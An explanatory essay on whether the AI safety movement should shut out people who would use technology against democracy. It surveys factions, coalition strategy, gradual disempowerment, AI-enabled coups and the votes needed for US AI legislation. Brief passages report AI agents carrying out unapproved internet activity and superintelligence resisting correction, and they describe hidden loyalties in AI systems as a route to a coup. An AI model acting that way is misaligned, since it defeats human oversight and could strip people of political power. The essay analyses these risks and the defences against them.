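# Should the AI safety movement exclude people who would use technology against democracy?

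## The AI safety movement and the question of whom to exclude

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders, campaigners and organisations that try to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its members most fear losing control of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Such a system might pursue goals that nobody intended, resist correction and, in the worst case, kill everyone. Many also fear what people could do with AI, from making biological weapons to seizing power. The movement has no central membership list, so it cannot formally expel anyone. But its members decide whom to hire, fund, invite and sign letters with, and they disagree about whether a person's attitude to democracy should count. Some want the widest possible alliance against a danger they think threatens everybody. Others would exclude anyone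 who wants to use technology to weaken the political power of ordinary people.

This dispute is spread across forum threads, essays, declarations and quarrels over hiring and events. No founding text sets it out, so any tidy summary of the sides is partly a reconstruction.

### From a forum to a political force

In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Richard Ngo (2025), a researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, divided the movement's history into three waves. His audience was effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out, with numbers where possible, how to do the most good. AI safety and effective altruism developed so closely together that Ngo treated them as one movement.

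The wave he called orientation ran from about 2005 to 2013, and its participants mostly thought and wrote. They gathered at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and on blogs such as LessWrong, which the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The idea at the root of the movement, as Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* summarises it, is that a superintelligence could destroy people without hating them, simply because they were in its way.

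The movement then mobilised, with money, books and companies. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, became the main funder and is now called Coefficient Giving. Its leaders were sceptical at first. Justen recalls in *A guide to the AI tribes* that its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote a cutting post about Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. OpenAI was founded in 2015. Its backers, including Elon Musk, feared that AI would otherwise end up in Google's hands, according to Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The worry about who would hold the technology is therefore nearly as old as the movement's institutions. The early circle also included people who would not later share its aims. DeepMind found its first investor, Peter Thiel, at a conference linked to Yudkowsky, and Africanews now describes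 the accelerationists, who oppose regulation of AI, as philosophically aligned with Thiel.

Ngo's third wave is the period when the movement began to affect the wider world. He includes in it the launch of ChatGPT, the open letters about AI, the government summits on AI safety and the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried. He argues that people who only think can safely reason about consequences alone, but that they need firm rules against lying and fraud once they run companies and foundations, and good character once they shape governments, because politics has few clear rules. A failed start-up hurts its founders, whereas bad regulation can harm everybody. By this reasoning, the choice of partners matters more now than it did in 2010, though Ngo does not conclude that the movement should push out anyone who might steer it wrong.

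Most of the political growth came after he spoke. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that for years preferred long blog posts and closed-door meetings to public campaigning, partly for fear that attention would set off a race to build the technology. As late as March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had carried out unapproved activities on the internet, and on 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that his accusation prompted several chief executives to call for a slowdown. Politicians took notice too. An account reproduced in the blogger Zvi's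 *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* describes a Washington meeting that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had arranged with one member of Congress. About six came, and they asked questions such as how much time was left.

The people who belong to the movement, or could claim to, have little in common beyond their fear of AI. Some are researchers at institutes, both old ones such as MIRI and new ones such as Resolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that Resolution had $160 million from Coefficient Giving and nearly 30 staff within months of its start. Others organise protests, in groups such as PauseAI, or run political committees. Many work for the companies that build the technology. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, signed a petition with 1,385 others asking the US government to pace AI development.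 Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes her guess that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the leading developers. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, has remarked that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

How people define "safety" can also exclude some researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that ended in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, not existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that equating safety with existential risk may drive away researchers who want safe AI for other reasons. A similar dispute began in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month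 pause in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed it, but researchers who study bias and discrimination objected that it neglected harms that AI companies were already causing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace how people came to see the dispute as one between two camps. They reject that picture because too many people hold views from both.

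*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) divides AI politics in the United States into six camps, though even a dozen might not have been too many by late 2026. The Tech Right, which gets money from venture capitalists and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants fast development and a single federal law that overrides state laws. AI Safety, which gets money from Anthropic and its staff, wants binding rules for the leading developers. AI Ethics focuses on present harms such as biased software. AI Populists, who draw on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, ask who controls the technology, and MAGA Populists on the right share much of their anger at Big Tech. Pragmatists work on the text of bills. Gage has a position of her own in these debates, since she directs the Higher Ground Institute, which helps progressive organisations adopt new technology. By her count, safety and populist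 committees spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections, and the Tech Right spent $27.9 million. The Democrats whom the safety network backed won and its Republicans mostly lost, but Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year, so it is hard to tell from the results what the money achieved.

### Fear of anarchy and fear of concentrated power

Ngo saw a deeper division beneath the factions, which he traced to two trends: technology multiplies what a talented individual can do, and bureaucracy keeps growing. People who focus on the power of individuals will see AI risk as anarchy. Designing a better biological weapon once took one of the world's best biologists, but soon anyone with a chatbot may be able to do it. The natural remedy is central control, which Ngo associated with Democrats and East Coast elites. People who focus on bureaucracy will see AI risk as concentration of power,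 in which a few people, firms or officials gain control that others can no longer check. Their remedy is to spread the technology widely, which Ngo associated with Republicans, the West Coast and Musk.

Each side's remedy worsens the danger that the other side fears. An agency strong enough to keep AI from every terrorist is also strong enough to abuse AI itself, and a model that anyone can download is available to everyone, including terrorists. Ngo hoped for a settlement modeled on the US Constitution, with checks and balances that both sides could trust. He told his audience that he leaned towards the side that fears concentrated power, and that he thought a Republican victory in the 2024 election was probably the better outcome.

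David Mathers, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that the fear of concentrated power belonged to the right. He pointed out that left-wing critics of technology have complained for years that a handful of companies hold unaccountable power, and that the antitrust revival among American progressives aims to break up that power. Many of these critics also distrust the security agencies and the firms that serve them. Mathers granted that most of them were hostile to AI safety at the time, but thought the two groups might still cooperate. Ngo accepted the point about corporate power but still argued that people inside government find it hard to oppose the growth of the state.

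Events since then have favoured Mathers. Gage's AI Populists, a faction of the left, organise around the question of who has power. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is looking for common ground with libertarians against government surveillance. Ngo was right that the fear of concentrated power exists on the right as well; The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes sceptics who dread vast power in the hands of a tiny elite. But if nearly everyone professes this fear, a movement can learn little from it about whom to trust. One commenter told Ngo that he had taken Musk's platform at face value. Ngo conceded that he should have separated what a group says from what it wants. He also suggested, though he thought this was probably a bit too cynical, that such people favour decentralisation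 until they can centralise power themselves.

### Which actors, and excluded from what

The democratic power of ordinary people is the ability of those without high office or great wealth to choose, constrain and remove their rulers through votes, work, taxes, protest and refusal to obey. Rulers have reason to heed their subjects between elections because they need them to work and, as soldiers and clerks, to carry out orders. AI that did this work could remove that reason. An anti-democratic actor is a person, company, group or state that tries to reduce ordinary people's democratic power or to place rulers beyond it. People dispute how to identify such actors, and the term covers at least four different kinds.

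Some people reject democracy in principle, and those who say so openly are easy to recognise. Authoritarian states belong in a similar category, whatever they claim to believe, and excluding them would do the most harm. The pseudonymous writer Tetraspace, in *Alignment to Evil*, treats the Chinese Communist Party as authoritarian but still concludes that human survival requires its agreement, because a halt to superintelligence research has to hold in China too.

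Others seek unchecked control of AI and may never have written anything against elections. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First accuses AI investors and executives in general of this, but the charge is harder to apply to a particular case. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin attacks a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated. The draft would let the federal government halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally took the case to a single court in Washington, and any order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin calls this a brake that is very hard to pull. He does not call Anthropic anti-democratic, and a company might want such terms as protection against arbitrary officials. In an earlier essay, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo argued that the AI safety movement's own strategies tend to gather power, whatever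 its members intend.

A third group would accept less democracy for the sake of safety, and many of its members would come from the movement itself. A commenter under Ngo's talk wrote that the movement must prepare for a world in which survival requires restricting openly available AI and perhaps centralising its development, and must be ready to win the struggle for power that follows. Centralised development need not end democracy, since a legislature could order it and later revoke the order, but it becomes dangerous when nobody can revoke it. AlgorithmWatch, an outside critic, complains in a position paper that people who talk of superintelligence as destiny already rank the subject above democratic governance.

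Finally, some people support an anti-democratic leader for other reasons, such as immigration, religion or wages. People also disagree about whether a particular leader is anti-democratic. Humans First claims to represent Donald Trump's base, though sources close to his administration told Axios that the group has no influence there. The group also employs McCoy as its "Head of Left Coalition". Someone who considers Trump anti-democratic would have to decide whether that judgment also applies to his voters or to groups that court them.

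What an actor is excluded from matters just as much. Joint demands require the least commitment from their supporters. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* describes a declaration on AI signed by more than 40 organisations, including faith and industry groups. In September 2026, the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon both called for restrictions on AI at the same conference in Washington. Sanders wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI altogether. Sharing a platform in this way gives each man publicity, but no budget and no say in the other's affairs.

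An organisation gives its members much more, including colleagues, unpublished research and a part in decisions. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, little more than two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the words. His case concerned conduct, or at least speech that might incite it, whereas Ngo says Resolution withdrew a job offer to him over his published political opinions.

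Third, members can refuse to fund a project. One foundation is so dominant that its refusal can determine whether the project exists at all. New donors may make it less dominant. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become very rich as their firms go public and to spend some of the money on politics, though he counts only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington ready to receive it. Groups can also turn down a donor.

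Public association is the loosest tie to the movement and the hardest to control. After someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, reporters found that the man under arrest had apparently posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Such a statement can go further and disavow a person or group by declaring publicly that they do not speak for the movement. Disavowal may be the only way to exclude people who never held a post or a grant.

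### The main positions

Advocates of a broad coalition want members to share one aim and be free to disagree about most other things. Sherman, for instance, would reach out to everyone worried about AI, whether the worry is about their children or a data centre next door. Tetraspace, interpreting MIRI's public stance, gives the sharpest version of this view: a "no authoritarians" condition would shrink the coalition before it had achieved anything, and people can fight over authoritarianism once they have survived. Advocates of exclusion reply that governments would write the terms of any halt, so authoritarian partners could end up controlling the superintelligence that follows. Tetraspace also takes this danger seriously. Advocates of limited cooperation would join almost anyone in making one stated demand, but would not share an organisation with them or endorse anything else. A left-wing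 campaigner, in *The current AI strategic landscape*, wants a movement that engages everyone but will not pretend to be conservative to build it. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, would rather have no popular movement, because he expects it to tie serious organisations to protesters whom the public sees as cranks.

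## How AI could reduce ordinary people's political power

Excluding someone from a movement prevents harm only if that person would have caused or contributed to it. Some accounts of how AI could make ordinary people lose their political power involve a deliberate plot, while others involve only ordinary business decisions, such as managers cutting costs.

### Why rulers have needed their people

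*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that rulers' need for their subjects' work, taxes and obedience may matter more to democratic power than elections do. It draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. A government that wants a motivated army has reason to give its soldiers political rights, and one that has to compete economically has reason to build schools. The effects can go well beyond what the rulers wanted. Authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which the paper counts among the main causes of both countries' turn to democracy two generations later.

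Even an autocrat who holds no elections needs people to staff his secret police and army. If he mistreats the population from which he recruits his soldiers, the soldiers may overthrow him or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse an order or carry it out slowly. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful people and organisations care about everyone else for two reasons: ordinary people make them money and can threaten their hold on power.

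This dependence has never guaranteed decent government, and states that needed their citizens have still robbed and murdered them. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that it limited how bad government could get, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, worries that democracy may be a lucky phase, tied to the kind of economy that has existed since the Industrial Revolution.

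### What changes when AI does the work

If AI becomes able to do most of this work better or more cheaply than people can, wages will fall first. For over a century, about 60 per cent of the United States' economic output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending now makes up around 70 per cent of output. People who lose their wages also lose most of their influence as customers, and a strike puts little pressure on an employer who can run the business without the strikers.

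If AI produces most of the economy's output, most tax revenue will then come from the firms that own or use it. The government will no longer depend on a healthy and educated workforce for its income, and spending on schools will stop paying for itself. Drago and Laine use this to answer the common reply that parents will always want human teachers. They argue that the state will have lost its reason to pay those teachers, even though parents may well still want them.

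Rulers turn to police and soldiers as a last resort, and the public's last protection is that those forces might refuse orders. AI could watch far more people than any human force can, and autonomous weapons could replace troops who might refuse to fire. A government that can foresee a protest and break it up has less to fear from public anger. AI could also replace civil servants. Kulveit and colleagues say AI officials would appeal to a ruler because they take no bribes, build no power base of their own and never object on grounds of conscience. Most citizens would welcome the end of bribery, but they would lose the protection that officials' objections gave them.

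Elections could continue, but a leader who loses one leaves office partly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying him if he stayed. Machines that obey whoever controls them would remove that pressure. The checks could fail at different times. Drago and Laine expect AI to master office work well before robots can do most physical work, so a government might be able to replace its clerks years before its infantry.

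### Seizing power with few accomplices

Coups have always needed accomplices. Plotters must win over officers, officers must be able to rely on their troops, and anyone involved may refuse or reveal the plot. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. They assume that AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyber attack, and that a few people control it.

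A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army or civil service later adopts. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and build up an advantage that nobody else can match. Each route requires someone who wants to seize power, but the people who make it possible may mean no harm. For example, an army that automates to spare its soldiers' lives also removes soldiers who might have refused to join a coup.

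Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to enforce rules against such misuse, check their systems for hidden loyalties, and share the most powerful ones with several independent bodies. They want governments to supervise developers more closely, set principles for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. Much of this would make plotters need accomplices again. If several bodies have equally good AI, for example, a plotter has to win over or defeat all of them.

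The case for exclusion is strongest here. Someone has to build a system with a hidden loyalty and get it past the company's checks, and the AI safety movement supplies some of the people who work at these companies. Its choices about whom to train, recommend and hire could therefore make a difference. But the most likely plotters are heads of state, military leaders and the heads of AI projects, whom the movement cannot dismiss. It can refuse to work for them or endorse them, but this matters less as AI improves, because a leader with a loyal AI workforce can do without the people who refuse. Exclusion would have to happen early, while human engineers still build the systems, and at that stage a future plotter may be hard to distinguish from other ambitious executives.

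### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without anyone planning it. They assume that AI improves step by step, without a sudden leap or a rebellion, until it can compete with people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship. A company that insists on human approval for every investment loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. A country that keeps people in charge of its ministries and defence falls behind one that does not. Everyone involved can regret the trend and still follow it, because anyone who holds out loses ground to competitors.

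Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of influence can just as easily do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both policy and culture. Solving the problem in one area can also move it to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they come to rely on the state, which no longer needs their taxes. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains the power to decide what they may see. The same incentives act on every institution, so none is safely placed to rescue the others.

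In the milder outcome, people could be richer than today, with less crime and better public services, but the questions they voted on would in practice already have been settled by AI systems. In the harsher outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

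Ordinary people could lose political power to AI without anyone intending it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI dangers by their causes, classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents. It places much of the remedy in how society adopts AI and whether people's economic needs are met. Expelling everyone who admires dictatorship from the AI safety movement would not stop banks from automating their loan desks. The movement's choice of partners could still affect the remedies, since AI companies have a financial interest in opposing some kinds of regulation. An ally who believes in elections but fights every tax on AI might increase this danger more than one who despises elections but supports such a tax.

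The proposed remedies are weak, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this loss of power. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, such as by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue, make democratic procedures faster and more representative, and develop AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But they regard limits on AI as stopgaps. The more a limit reduces profits, the harder companies will try to avoid it, and if only some countries accept limits, the strongest economies may end up in the states whose people have the least power.

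The argument by Kulveit and colleagues is most open to question where it assumes that people will not stop the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines their account along with a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That is a strong assumption, because a gradual loss takes years, and for much of that time people would still have votes, jobs and the ability to strike. The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 show that alarm can spread quickly even among chief executives, but rogue AI agents caused that alarm, and a slow loss of influence may never produce a comparable shock. No state has yet run without its people's work, so the central claim remains untested.

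### States that can live without their citizens' work

Drago and Laine treat countries that depend on oil and minerals as the closest thing to a test of their argument. Many of these countries have slower growth and worse government than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Rulers who can get their money from natural resources have little reason to invest in their people. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on companies and governments everywhere, which they call the intelligence curse.

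In Drago and Laine's account, AI would replace office workers first. Firms would start by hiring fewer juniors, because AI can do the simplest tasks and this avoids the bad publicity of dismissing anyone. A recession or a poor quarter would then give them an excuse for layoffs, and the cuts would move up through management as the systems improved. As income shifted from wages to profits, states would rely less on income taxes and more on corporate taxes. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied on average 11.5 per cent of state revenue in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when ordinary countries' accounts start to look like those of oil states.

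The historical evidence is mixed. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, and nearly three quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day, but the World Bank also blames a long history of war and authoritarian rule. Most published research finds that resource wealth harms democracy, while other credible studies find no effect, an effect only under certain conditions, or even a benefit. Drago and Laine cite a more instructive comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies with similar resource income per head. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers like Oman's built welfare states to placate people they feared would revolt.

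Even people whose taxes hardly matter can influence their rulers by threatening to revolt. Drago and Laine do not find this reassuring, because a ruler can return to repression once the threat has passed, and surveillance and armed drones may make revolt hopeless. They also think AI is worse than oil, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army and has to plan for when the oil runs out.

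The intelligence curse could happen without a conspiracy, but only if rulers give in to the temptation to neglect their people, and some have not. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it put the money into a fund now worth over $300,000 per inhabitant. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine still expect rulers to follow their incentives in the long run, because states compete. If a country that neglects its people can outproduce and outfight one that looks after them, the kinder country may have to copy it or lose. This part of the argument assumes that several powers develop AI at a similar pace. If one country or company gained a decisive lead, competition would no longer force it to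 neglect people, and the outcome would depend on who was in charge.

Drago and Laine want to change the incentives by changing the technology. They would build defences against AI catastrophes, spread AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and bring institutions closer to the public. They think the defences would also help democracy, because fear of catastrophe drives the demand for central control, including some of the safety movement's own proposals. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) discusses this tension between centralised safety and democratisation. Drago has a business interest in the answer, as he co-founded Workshop Labs, which promotes a privacy-preserving approach to AI.

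Expelling people from a movement would not change how much revenue a government gets from AI. But if Masi and Ricciuti are right that institutions have to be sound before the money arrives, the choice of partners matters somewhat. A coalition that helped weaken courts or elections in return for a quick law on AI would damage the kind of institutions that seem to have protected Norway.

### The argument that AI spreads power

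Many people see the opposite trend. In the discussion under Ngo's talk, a commenter called Larks pointed out that few people could draw in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli until an AI image generator let everyone do it. Larks saw the same pattern in diagnosing illness, translating documents and reviewing contracts, where AI gives ordinary people skills without taking them from those who already had them. The professionals who face new competition then ask for regulation. Larks argued that such regulation shifts power from technology companies and ordinary people to the government and established producers. On this view, left-wing critics who support regulation in the name of decentralisation are in fact centralising power.

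Ozzie Gooen replied that the image generator also moves power from media companies such as Studio Ghibli to a few AI companies. OpenAI offers the tool because it suits its business, and could withdraw it, at least until much better open models exist. New companies often subsidise their customers at first and exploit them later. Larks thought this was beside the point, because a service that may get worse one day still spreads power now. That answer works for a picture, which the user keeps, but is less convincing for anything people come to depend on. Gooen concluded that AI art centralises power in some ways and decentralises it in others.

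Another commenter, Matrice Jacobine, objected that image generation was a poor example for critics of big technology companies, because the most popular image models are open and anyone can download them. Jacobine argued that restricting these models would concentrate power and antagonise the free software community. Another commenter, Sharmake, mostly agreed but thought the safety movement might one day have to block open models that help people make biological weapons.

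Masley makes a democratic argument from ordinary people's choices. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, and he objects that campaigners who claim nobody is asking for AI shut millions of users out of the debate. He also reports that Americans think AI is more likely to make society worse than better. These attitudes are compatible, because someone can benefit every time they use a chatbot and still lose out when employers and governments use the same technology to do without them. Another commenter, titotal, made the related point that AI can take artists' jobs by drawing more cheaply than they do, even if it doesn't draw better.

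Drago and Laine's comparison of bronze and iron weapons helps distinguish new abilities from political power. Bronze weapons were effective, but bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could have them, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread and economic inequality fell. Iron gave ordinary men a new ability and also made rulers need them in large numbers. An image generator gives people a new ability without making rulers need them. Larks's case would be far stronger if AI made ordinary people more valuable to employers and armies. The kind of AI that Drago and Laine want to build is meant to make them more valuable, at least to employers.

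## What a broad coalition gains

The main practical reason for wanting a broad coalition is to pass laws. Most remedies for AI's dangers, including taxes on AI companies and limits on what they may build, require legislation, and passing it takes votes from people who agree on little else.

A movement of only people who fear extinction would be small. In a 2025 poll by Seismic that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls a small protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 the largest AI safety protest in US history. Six months earlier, hundreds of people attended a planning meeting about a single data centre in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 inhabitants. More than a hundred spoke against the project, and the meeting lasted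 past two in the morning. One organiser described a crowd that ranged from goths to grandmothers with walkers.

A broad coalition can also reach more politicians, because they listen more readily to their own side. Brendan Steinhauser helped build the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and his wife Randan worked under the former education secretary Betsy DeVos. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Shapira interviews them about their work to bring Republicans, parents and religious leaders into the campaign against AI catastrophe. Leicht expects that a presidential candidate on the unorthodox right might hear out a donor who cares about AI safety, but not one with roots in the Democratic establishment. He thinks a left-wing populist would refuse to deal with any group tied to the AI companies, so no single organisation could approach both.

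Having allies in both parties also helps a movement keep some influence when one party loses power. A movement with only Republican allies would have seen them lose Congress in November 2026, and one with only Democratic allies still faces a Republican president until January 2029. A reader commenting on Transformer's article wrote that a purely left-wing movement will not influence a right-wing administration.

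Finally, people find it harder to dismiss a demand as party politics when opponents make it together. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it could be done safely and with public support, relied on this effect, as did the later Pro-Human AI Declaration. But signatories from left and right did not have to agree on who would enforce a prohibition or what to give up for it, and no government has since imposed one. Their agreement shows that opponents will sign the same demand, but not that they would vote for the same law.

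### The argument from survival

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more fundamental reason for breadth. Human extinction from superintelligence would defeat everyone's aims, so everyone has a reason to help prevent it. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) argues for stopping the development of superintelligence everywhere. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the book's website, they answer people who wanted them to oppose AI art and robotic weapons too, and who argued that "anti-AI" is a simpler message than "anti-superintelligence". They decline, whatever the merits of those causes, because every extra demand drives away the people who reject it, and a long list would leave too few countries and factions to stop superintelligence.

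Yudkowsky and Soares urge people who care about other AI issues, such as drones, self-driving cars and AI in schools, to work on them separately. But they promise to work without hesitation with people they disagree with politically. Tetraspace uses the same reasoning to argue against shutting out authoritarian governments.

Their historical example is the Cold War. East and West each regarded the other as a terrible threat to humanity, but both treated nuclear annihilation as a different kind of danger from ideological defeat, so they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperated on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that bitter enemies can cooperate to survive, but weaker evidence that they should join the same movement, since neither power gave the other any say in its own affairs and both kept their weapons in case the other cheated.

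The argument also depends on people believing in the danger. A ruler who expects to control superintelligence, and to control everyone else through it, does not share the common interest in stopping it, although he might welcome a halt that slowed his rivals. People who believe in the danger may still disagree about which disaster is more likely. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain without a halt has reason to accept almost any ally, while someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is more likely has reason to be choosier, because an ally who helps prevent extinction might bring about a dictatorship.

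### The votes a federal law needs

Suppose that in 2027 the Democrats want to require independent safety tests of the most powerful AI models. CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026) gives the final Senate count after the November 2026 elections as 56 seats to 44 in their favor, and *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson, 2026) reports an estimate of 259 to 176 for the House. A simple majority can pass most bills, but senators can prolong debate to prevent a vote (a filibuster), and it normally takes 60 of the 100 senators to end the debate. If President Trump then vetoed the bill, Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override him.

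| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These figures assume that everyone votes and no Democrat defects, though one Democratic senator, John Fetterman, often does. Winning even four of the 44 Republicans may be hard. The New Republic's *Why I’m Nervous as Hell* argues that three might support a Democratic bill but the fourth almost never will, because whoever supplies the deciding vote can expect a well-financed challenger in the next Republican primary. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies the filibuster, told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republicans might have to move so far from the Democrats' starting point that it attracted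 a dozen or more. Both predictions can be true, because a senator is much safer as one of twelve Republicans supporting a bill than as the fourth, especially if churches and parents' groups at home asked for it.

The Democrats could get round the 60-vote rule in two ways. One is a special procedure that lets budget bills pass with 51 votes, but it is strictly limited to spending and taxes. A tax on AI companies might qualify, while a rule on safety testing probably would not. The other is to abolish the filibuster by majority vote. Chuck Schumer, whom the Democrats kept as their Senate leader on 1 December, has refused to say whether he would support that (Mesa, 2026, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*). Trump could still veto a bill passed either way, and he has said he expects to veto many bills and then bargain over changes (Shutt and Figueroa, *Schumer Defeats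 Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*). So until 2029 a federal law on AI needs either his signature or the votes of 42 Republicans across the two chambers.

Support from both parties matters most for passing new federal laws. Blocking a bill takes only 41 senators, so the Democrats could stop a federal law that overrode state rules without a single Republican. A movement that mainly wanted to protect existing state laws could therefore rely on one party. New state laws do not always require both parties either. Encode, an advocacy group, helped pass AI laws in California and New York, where Democrats control the legislatures. A member of the group told the interviewer Qureshi that many companies were already submitting safety plans voluntarily, and that the real gain was in building the states' capacity to regulate.

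### The vote against the moratorium

The best-known success of a broad coalition came in July 2025, when 99 of the 100 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. In Leicht's account, public support for regulation reached the Senate largely through Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, and senators believed the opposition to the moratorium was genuine. The moratorium's supporters had no good answer to it. Leicht writes in his later essay that the alliance against the moratorium was "almost impossibly broad", ranging from Democratic convention-goers to people who could have edited the right-wing site Breitbart News.

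Breadth probably helped here. Republicans controlled the Senate, so Democrats alone could not have removed the moratorium. But the size of the majority is a poor measure of how many senators the alliance persuaded, because politicians often join the winning side once they know which it is. State politicians in both parties also had their own reason to defend their powers. The AI safety movement can claim only part of the credit, since Leicht judges that PauseAI's contribution was tiny compared with Bannon's.

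The same alliance has found it harder to agree on what should replace the moratorium. In 2026, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte presented the Great American AI Act, a nearly 300-page draft. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules for leading AI developers into federal law, made them easier to enforce and funded the federal centre that tests AI models. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Leicht thought that the draft offered real gains in safety, but that it was debatable whether they justified overriding state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft outright. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group co-founded by the former congressman Brad Carson, ran advertisements against Trahan, including one that showed a candlelight vigil for dead children.

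Leicht's explanation is that most members of the alliance, such as unions and child safety groups, would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on the most powerful models. The safety groups had needed those members to defeat the moratorium and could not easily make a deal without them afterwards. He admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. The safety groups also expected better offers later, and the election gives that expectation some support, since Democrats will now write the bills. Still, the alliance's breadth made a deal harder to reach, because passing a bill requires members to settle what each will give up, while stopping one only requires them to agree that it is bad.

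### The 2026 midterms

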